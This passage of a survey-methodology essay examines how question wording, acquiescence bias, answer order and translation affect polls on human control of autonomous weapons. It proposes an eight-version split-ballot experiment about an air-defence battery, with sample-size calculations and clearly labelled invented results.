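That is more than the best recent measurements suggest. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts randomly gave people in the US and China either a claim or its negation, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or the same sentence with "did not". Without acquiescence, as many people should accept the claim as reject its negation, but the two shares differed on most questions. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated part of the study in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence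 Bias* and found an average difference of about 12 points on a low-quality online panel but only 5 on a better one. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an older estimate by Krosnick of around 10 percent. Acquiescence of that size would explain between a quarter and two-thirds of ARI's gap. These tests mostly concerned facts that many people didn't know, and people may agree less automatically when they have a view of their own.

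ARI's third question allows a better comparison because requiring approval before an AI system can kill is almost the exact opposite of letting it decide alone. The question also contains neither "entirely" nor "ever". The requirement had 72 percent support, but only 57 percent rejected letting the machine decide alone. "Entirely" can't explain that 15-point difference, though "ever" might explain some of it, because it can make people think of exceptions that a general rule doesn't bring to mind.

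The second question also has an odd format that may have confused people. It begins "Do you believe", which calls for a yes or no, but the answers run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It ends "without a human making the final decision", and a hurried reader could have chosen "agree" to mean that a human should make the final decision.

Hill and Roberts correct for acquiescence by averaging the results for a statement and its opposite, which assumes that the bias is equally strong in both directions. Doing the same with ARI's two questions gives 64 or 65 percent for human approval (the average of 72 and 57) and 21 percent against (the average of 13 and 29). The correction is rough, because the two questions are not exact opposites and the same people answered both, but it still leaves a clear majority for approval.

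The last two questions produced nearly identical results, but question format may still affect answers. "Support" and "yes" both favour the human, and respondents had recently answered almost the same question, so many probably repeated their earlier answer.

### Research, deployment and a human's final decision

On 25 February, Morning Consult polled 1,976 US adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's technology. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 percent wanted a human to always make the final decision before lethal force is used.

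"Always" and "any" are as absolute as "ever", but the result was still 79 percent. This is further reason to think ARI's 57 percent is due more to which position people support by agreeing than to the word "ever". The comparison is tentative because the published memo summarises the 79 percent result without printing the question.

The poll also asked about building "AI-controlled weapons". Forty-nine percent would research but not deploy them, 21 percent would develop and deploy them, 13 percent opposed any research, and 17 percent chose none of these. An opponent of the weapons can correctly report that 62 percent are against deployment, and a supporter can correctly report that 70 percent favour research, because the 49 percent who would research but not deploy them count toward both totals.

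The 79 and 21 percent could include some of the same people, even though the figures happen to add up to 100. Someone could want the army to deploy an AI-controlled weapon that fires only when an officer approves. Among Republicans, 81 percent wanted the human decision and 48 percent thought the US must develop these weapons to stay ahead of adversaries, so at least 29 percent held both views.

The format seems to have made little difference in one case. When Morning Consult asked whether people agreed that the US should research and develop the weapons even if it chose not to deploy them, 71 percent did, compared with 70 percent in the three-way choice. The difference was large for questions about technology companies. Sixty-seven percent believed that these companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, but only 53 percent would let them restrict that use when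 the alternative was giving the military full access for national security. The second question forced a choice, but it also added a reason to choose the other side, so the 14-point gap can't all be attributed to acquiescence.

### Choosing the answers

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends offering a choice between two statements instead of asking people whether they agree with one. For human control, the statements might be "The battery should fire only if an operator approves" and "The battery should be able to fire without an operator's approval". People's tendency to agree then favors neither answer. A pollster who has to keep an agree–disagree question can give random halves of the sample opposite statements and average the results.

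A scale can also name the thing it measures, from "very acceptable" to "very unacceptable" instead of from "agree" to "disagree". The review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* reports that such scales measure opinions better. But they have to be balanced. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes one with four positive answers, from "completely" to "a little bit", and only one negative answer, "not at all". On that scale, someone mildly opposed to autonomous weapons would have to choose between "a little bit" and "not at all".

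People with no opinion will usually pick an answer if the list has no "don't know" option. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found that only 11 percent of the questions in a database of AI surveys offered "I don't know". ARI's poll did offer "not sure", and about one in seven people chose it. However, offering that option doesn't eliminate acquiescence. On the better of the two panels that Cruz and colleagues used, reversing a statement changed answers most when "not sure" was available.

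Another approach is to inform people before asking them. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 US adults read a briefing on lethal autonomous weapons, then two arguments for a treaty banning them and two against. Afterwards, 74 percent favoured working towards the treaty, 26 percent opposed it, and fewer than 1 percent gave no opinion. The dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz over context lacked a two-sided test like this. Sixty percent were convinced by the argument that the weapons could be more accurate, keep soldiers safer and be important against rivals who ignore a ban, yet most still favoured the treaty.

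The survey had no comparison group without the briefing, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds because of the arguments. An argument for the ban came both first and last, which may have helped that side. The proposal also included UN inspections, and some of the 26 percent may have objected only to those. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that support had been 81 percent in 2024.

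**Answer order.** People reading a list on a screen tend to choose answers near the top, while people hearing it by telephone tend to choose those near the end. Pew Research Center randomises the order of unordered answers and reverses scales for half the sample, which spreads the effect evenly but doesn't remove it. If respondents to the ARI poll saw "strongly agree" at the top of the list, as in the published results, answer order and acquiescence would both have pushed them toward agreement.

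"Human control" is hard to translate. German *Kontrolle* and French *contrôle* can both mean checking or inspection, so a German or French respondent might picture someone who watches the system, while a British respondent pictures someone who commands it. Describing an action avoids most of this problem, because "fires only if an operator approves" leaves less room for interpretation. A second translator who hasn't seen the original should then translate the text back, so that the pollster can compare the two versions.

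Even when a question is translated perfectly, people in some countries agree with survey statements more readily than people in others. *Clusters of cultures* cites research that found this tendency, called acquiescence, to be stronger in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. A ranking of countries by agreement with a statement about weapons therefore partly reflects acquiescence.

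In all but one of the questions ARI sponsored about human approval or judgment, agreeing meant supporting the position ARI argues for. Support for that position was lowest on the exception, the question containing "ever". A missile manufacturer could ask whether a missile battery should be allowed to stop an incoming missile when there is no time to consult anyone, and would probably find most people in favour.

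Adding a single consideration to a question can change the answers, even when neither version is false. In January 2003, Pew found 68 percent support for military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43 percent when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

Sponsors also choose what to publish and what to put first. Morning Consult titled its memo on the February survey *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), while ITIF's headline was about the 53 percent who would let companies set limits. ARI published the full wording of its questions, including the one least favourable to its case, so anyone can compare them.

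ARI asked whether the military should adopt safeguards against AI in both domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and 66 percent said yes. Even with the wording available, this result is hard to use because the question is double-barrelled, like the February item on transparency and human control, so we can't tell how many people cared about weapons.

### An experiment with eight versions

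A split-ballot experiment can separate three things that existing polls combine: whether respondents read that the machine is faster, whether experts can explain its reasoning, and whether the human approves the shot or only supervises. Each has two options, which makes eight versions of the question, and each respondent sees one at random.

| What varies | One half of the sample reads | The other half reads |
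|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nothing about speed | "The battery fires sooner than in the operator setting." |
| Explanation | Experts "can explain" the computer's identification | Experts "cannot explain" it |
| Human role | "It fires only if the operator approves." | "It fires unless the operator stops it." |

In full, the version with no mention of speed, an explainable computer and human approval could read:

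> An air-defence battery protects an air base. Its computer uses radar to identify enemy missiles. After an attack, experts can explain why the computer identified an object as a missile. The army can use either of two settings.
>
> Automatic setting: The battery fires as soon as the computer identifies a missile. No operator is involved.
>
> Operator setting: The battery first shows the object to an operator. It fires only if the operator approves.
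>
> Which setting should the army use? Automatic setting / Operator setting / Don't know

The version that changes all three would be:

> An air-defence battery protects an air base. Its computer uses radar to identify enemy missiles. After an attack, experts cannot explain why the computer identified an object as a missile. The army can use either of two settings.
>
> Automatic setting: The battery fires as soon as the computer identifies a missile. No operator is involved. The battery fires sooner than in the operator setting.
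>
> Operator setting: The battery first shows the object to an operator. It fires unless the operator stops it.
>
> Which setting should the army use? Automatic setting / Operator setting / Don't know

Both settings use the same computer, so people cannot avoid one that experts cannot explain by choosing the operator. If more people choose the operator when experts cannot explain the computer, they want a person as a safeguard against it.

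A supervised battery would normally fire at once, so the claim that the automatic setting fires sooner would be false. To keep that claim true, the battery in every version shows the object to the operator before firing. The two human roles then differ only in what happens if the operator does nothing.

The text doesn't mention accuracy, so respondents will make their own assumptions about it. The pollster can ask them afterward which setting they think is more likely to hit an airliner by mistake. If people who read about speed also rate the automatic setting as more accurate, part of the apparent effect of speed comes from that belief.

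The experiment also doesn't make anyone choose between approval and supervision. Even if equal shares of people preferred each role to having no operator, many might still favour one role over the other. A final question could ask everyone to compare the two directly. Because the target is a missile, the results wouldn't carry over to a weapon that attacks people, which would need its own experiment.

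### How many people it takes

The sample must be large enough to detect an effect worth knowing about. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. In its guidelines on sample size, the business school Wharton (2021) describes 80 percent power as a frequent benchmark, usually with a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that isn't there. To meet both standards, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance error. That figure is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false positive at 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives the 80 percent chance of detection.

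For two groups with answers near 50 percent, the number needed in each is:

n = 2.8² × 2 × p(1−p)/d²

Here d is the smallest effect the pollster wants to detect. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, this gives 7.84 × 0.5/0.0025 = 1,568, or about 1,570 people per side and 3,140 in all.

Those 3,140 people are enough to test all three changes, because each change splits the whole sample in half. Half the respondents read about speed and half don't, regardless of what else they read, and explanation and human role are divided the same way. The difference between the two halves' answers is called a main effect. Each of the eight versions needs only about 390 respondents, while three separate experiments would need three times the total sample.

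An interaction, where the effect of one change depends on another, is harder to detect. For example, mentioning speed might lower support for the operator by 8 points when the operator approves but by 3 when the operator supervises, an interaction of 5 points. Measuring it means comparing four groups, each a quarter of the sample, and the errors of all four add up. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that the chance error is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people, about 12,540 here. The post's "16 times" applies when the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which its author considers a reasonable default. An interaction of 2.5 points would take about 50,000 people.

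The next table gives the smallest effects that different samples can detect with 80 percent power.

| Total sample | Main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.9 points | 17.7 points |
| 2,000 | 6.3 points | 12.5 points |
| 3,140 | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 12,540 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |

Ordinary polls are too small to detect subtle wording effects. YouGov's *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026) split 1,107 Americans into two groups to test whether the labels "hawk" and "dove" changed answers about military force. With about 550 people per group and percentages near 50, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 6 points.

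Weighting increases the number of respondents needed. The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 people, and its published margin of error implies that weighting made the survey about as precise as an unweighted one with 8 percent fewer people. A similar loss would raise the required sample from 3,140 to about 3,400.

Careless respondents increase the sample size a survey needs. If one in five picks an answer at random, a true effect of 5 points shrinks to 4, and detecting it takes 4,900 people. Cruz and colleagues found that attention checks alone couldn't make up for a poor panel, so a pollster with a fixed budget may do better with fewer people from a good panel than with more from a bad one.

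Comparing countries also means estimating an interaction. To find out whether mentioning speed changes answers by 5 points more in Germany than in France, a pollster needs about 6,270 people in each country.

### Finding the delay people will accept

The eight versions test whether mentioning speed matters but not how much delay people will accept. A separate question can vary the delay and hold everything else constant:

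> A missile will reach an air base in about 80 seconds. Before approving a shot, an operator needs [one second / ten seconds / one minute] to check the object on the radar screen. Should the battery fire at once or wait for the operator's decision? Fire at once / Wait for the operator / Don't know

The question gives the time before impact because respondents would find it hard to judge the delay without it. With 80 seconds, even a one-minute check leaves about 20 seconds for the interceptor. The question omits the chance that a missile gets through so that it tests only the effect of delay.

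Each respondent should see only one delay, because follow-up questions with longer delays would reveal what the pollster is testing. If support is near 50 percent, detecting a 5-point difference between any two delays takes about 1,570 people per delay, or about 4,700 for three delays.

Support may not fall steadily as the delay grows. A one-second check may sound like a formality, so more people might choose to wait ten seconds than one. If support is low at one second, highest at ten and low again at a minute, respondents probably care whether the check is real as well as how long it takes.

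Testing three delays can't locate an exact limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent would wait one second, 68 percent ten seconds and 52 percent a minute. The 2-point drop between one and ten seconds could be due to chance, but the 16-point drop between ten seconds and a minute is far outside its margin of error of about 3.4 points. The pollster could accurately report that support fell somewhere between ten seconds and a minute, but couldn't be certain that a majority would wait a minute, because the 52 percent has its own margin of 2.5 points. Adding versions with 20 and 40 seconds would narrow the range but require about 3,140 more people.

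### Reporting the result

All the figures in this table are invented. They show the share of respondents who chose the operator setting in an imaginary run of the eight-version experiment with 3,140 people.

| Invented results | Speed not mentioned | Automatic setting is faster |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable, operator approves | 67% | 60% |
| Explainable, operator supervises | 61% | 58% |
| Not explainable, operator approves | 73% | 64% |
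| Not explainable, operator supervises | 67% | 62% |

Mentioning speed lowered support for an operator by 6 points, from an average of 67 percent in the four figures without speed to 61 percent in the four with it. The margin of error on each main effect is about 3.4 points, which puts the true effect of speed between roughly 3 and 9 points. Describing the computer as unexplainable raised support by 5 points, from 61.5 to 66.5 percent. Support was 4 points higher for an operator who approves (66 percent) than for one who supervises (62 percent).

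A fair summary would read, "Between 58 and 73 percent preferred to involve an operator, depending on the wording. Mentioning that the automatic setting fires sooner lowered support by 6 points, with a margin of 3.4, but a majority chose the operator in every version." A campaigner who published only the 73 percent, or a manufacturer who published only the 58, would be quoting a real result but misleading readers about the others.

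The experiment hasn't shown an interaction, meaning that the effect of mentioning speed depends on the operator's role. Mentioning speed lowered support by 8 points when the operator approves and by 4 when the operator supervises. Each effect has a margin of about 4.8 points, so only the 8-point drop is statistically significant. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that speed matters only when people must approve each shot, and the research-methods blog Data Colada identifies this mistake as a common one. The right test compares the two effects with each other. They differ by 4 points, which is within the margin of about 6.7 points for that difference.

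Researchers should also preregister the comparisons they care about. This design allows seven tests: three main effects, three interactions between pairs and one among all three. If nothing had any effect, there would still be about a 30 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one test would look significant. The published report should give the exact wording, the answer order, the "don't know" share and the results for all eight versions of the question.

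### Faults that pretesting should catch

Pretesting usually starts with interviews in which people answer the question and explain aloud what they think it means. It should look for these faults:

- **Misunderstood roles.** People can't say what the battery does if the operator does nothing. In that case, approval and supervision are the same to them.
- **The wrong weapon.** Someone reads about a missile battery but pictures an armed drone hunting people.
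- **Unintended meanings.** "Cannot explain" sounds like "doesn't work" or "the army is hiding something".
- **Disbelief.** People don't accept that the automatic setting is faster, or that anyone can check a radar screen in one second.
- **A missing answer.** Several people want an operator for some targets but not others, or reject the battery altogether, and settle for "don't know".
- **Unequal wording.** One setting sounds modern or responsible and the other reckless, even though the facts are the same.
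- **Spillover.** Earlier questions about a current war, or about AI taking jobs, are still on people's minds when they reach this one.
- **Length.** On a telephone screen, people choose before they have scrolled to the last sentence, which is the one that describes the operator.
- **Drift in translation.** Interviews in each language reveal that the same sentence describes a commander in one country and an observer in another.

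After the interviews, a pilot with about 200 people can measure how long respondents take and how many choose "don't know". It can't estimate the effects, because the margin of error on each would be about 14 points. The pilot can also test comprehension by asking afterwards what happens if the operator does nothing. If this question stays in the main survey, analysts should keep respondents who get it wrong. Some versions may be harder to understand than others, so dropping these respondents could leave groups that are no longer comparable.
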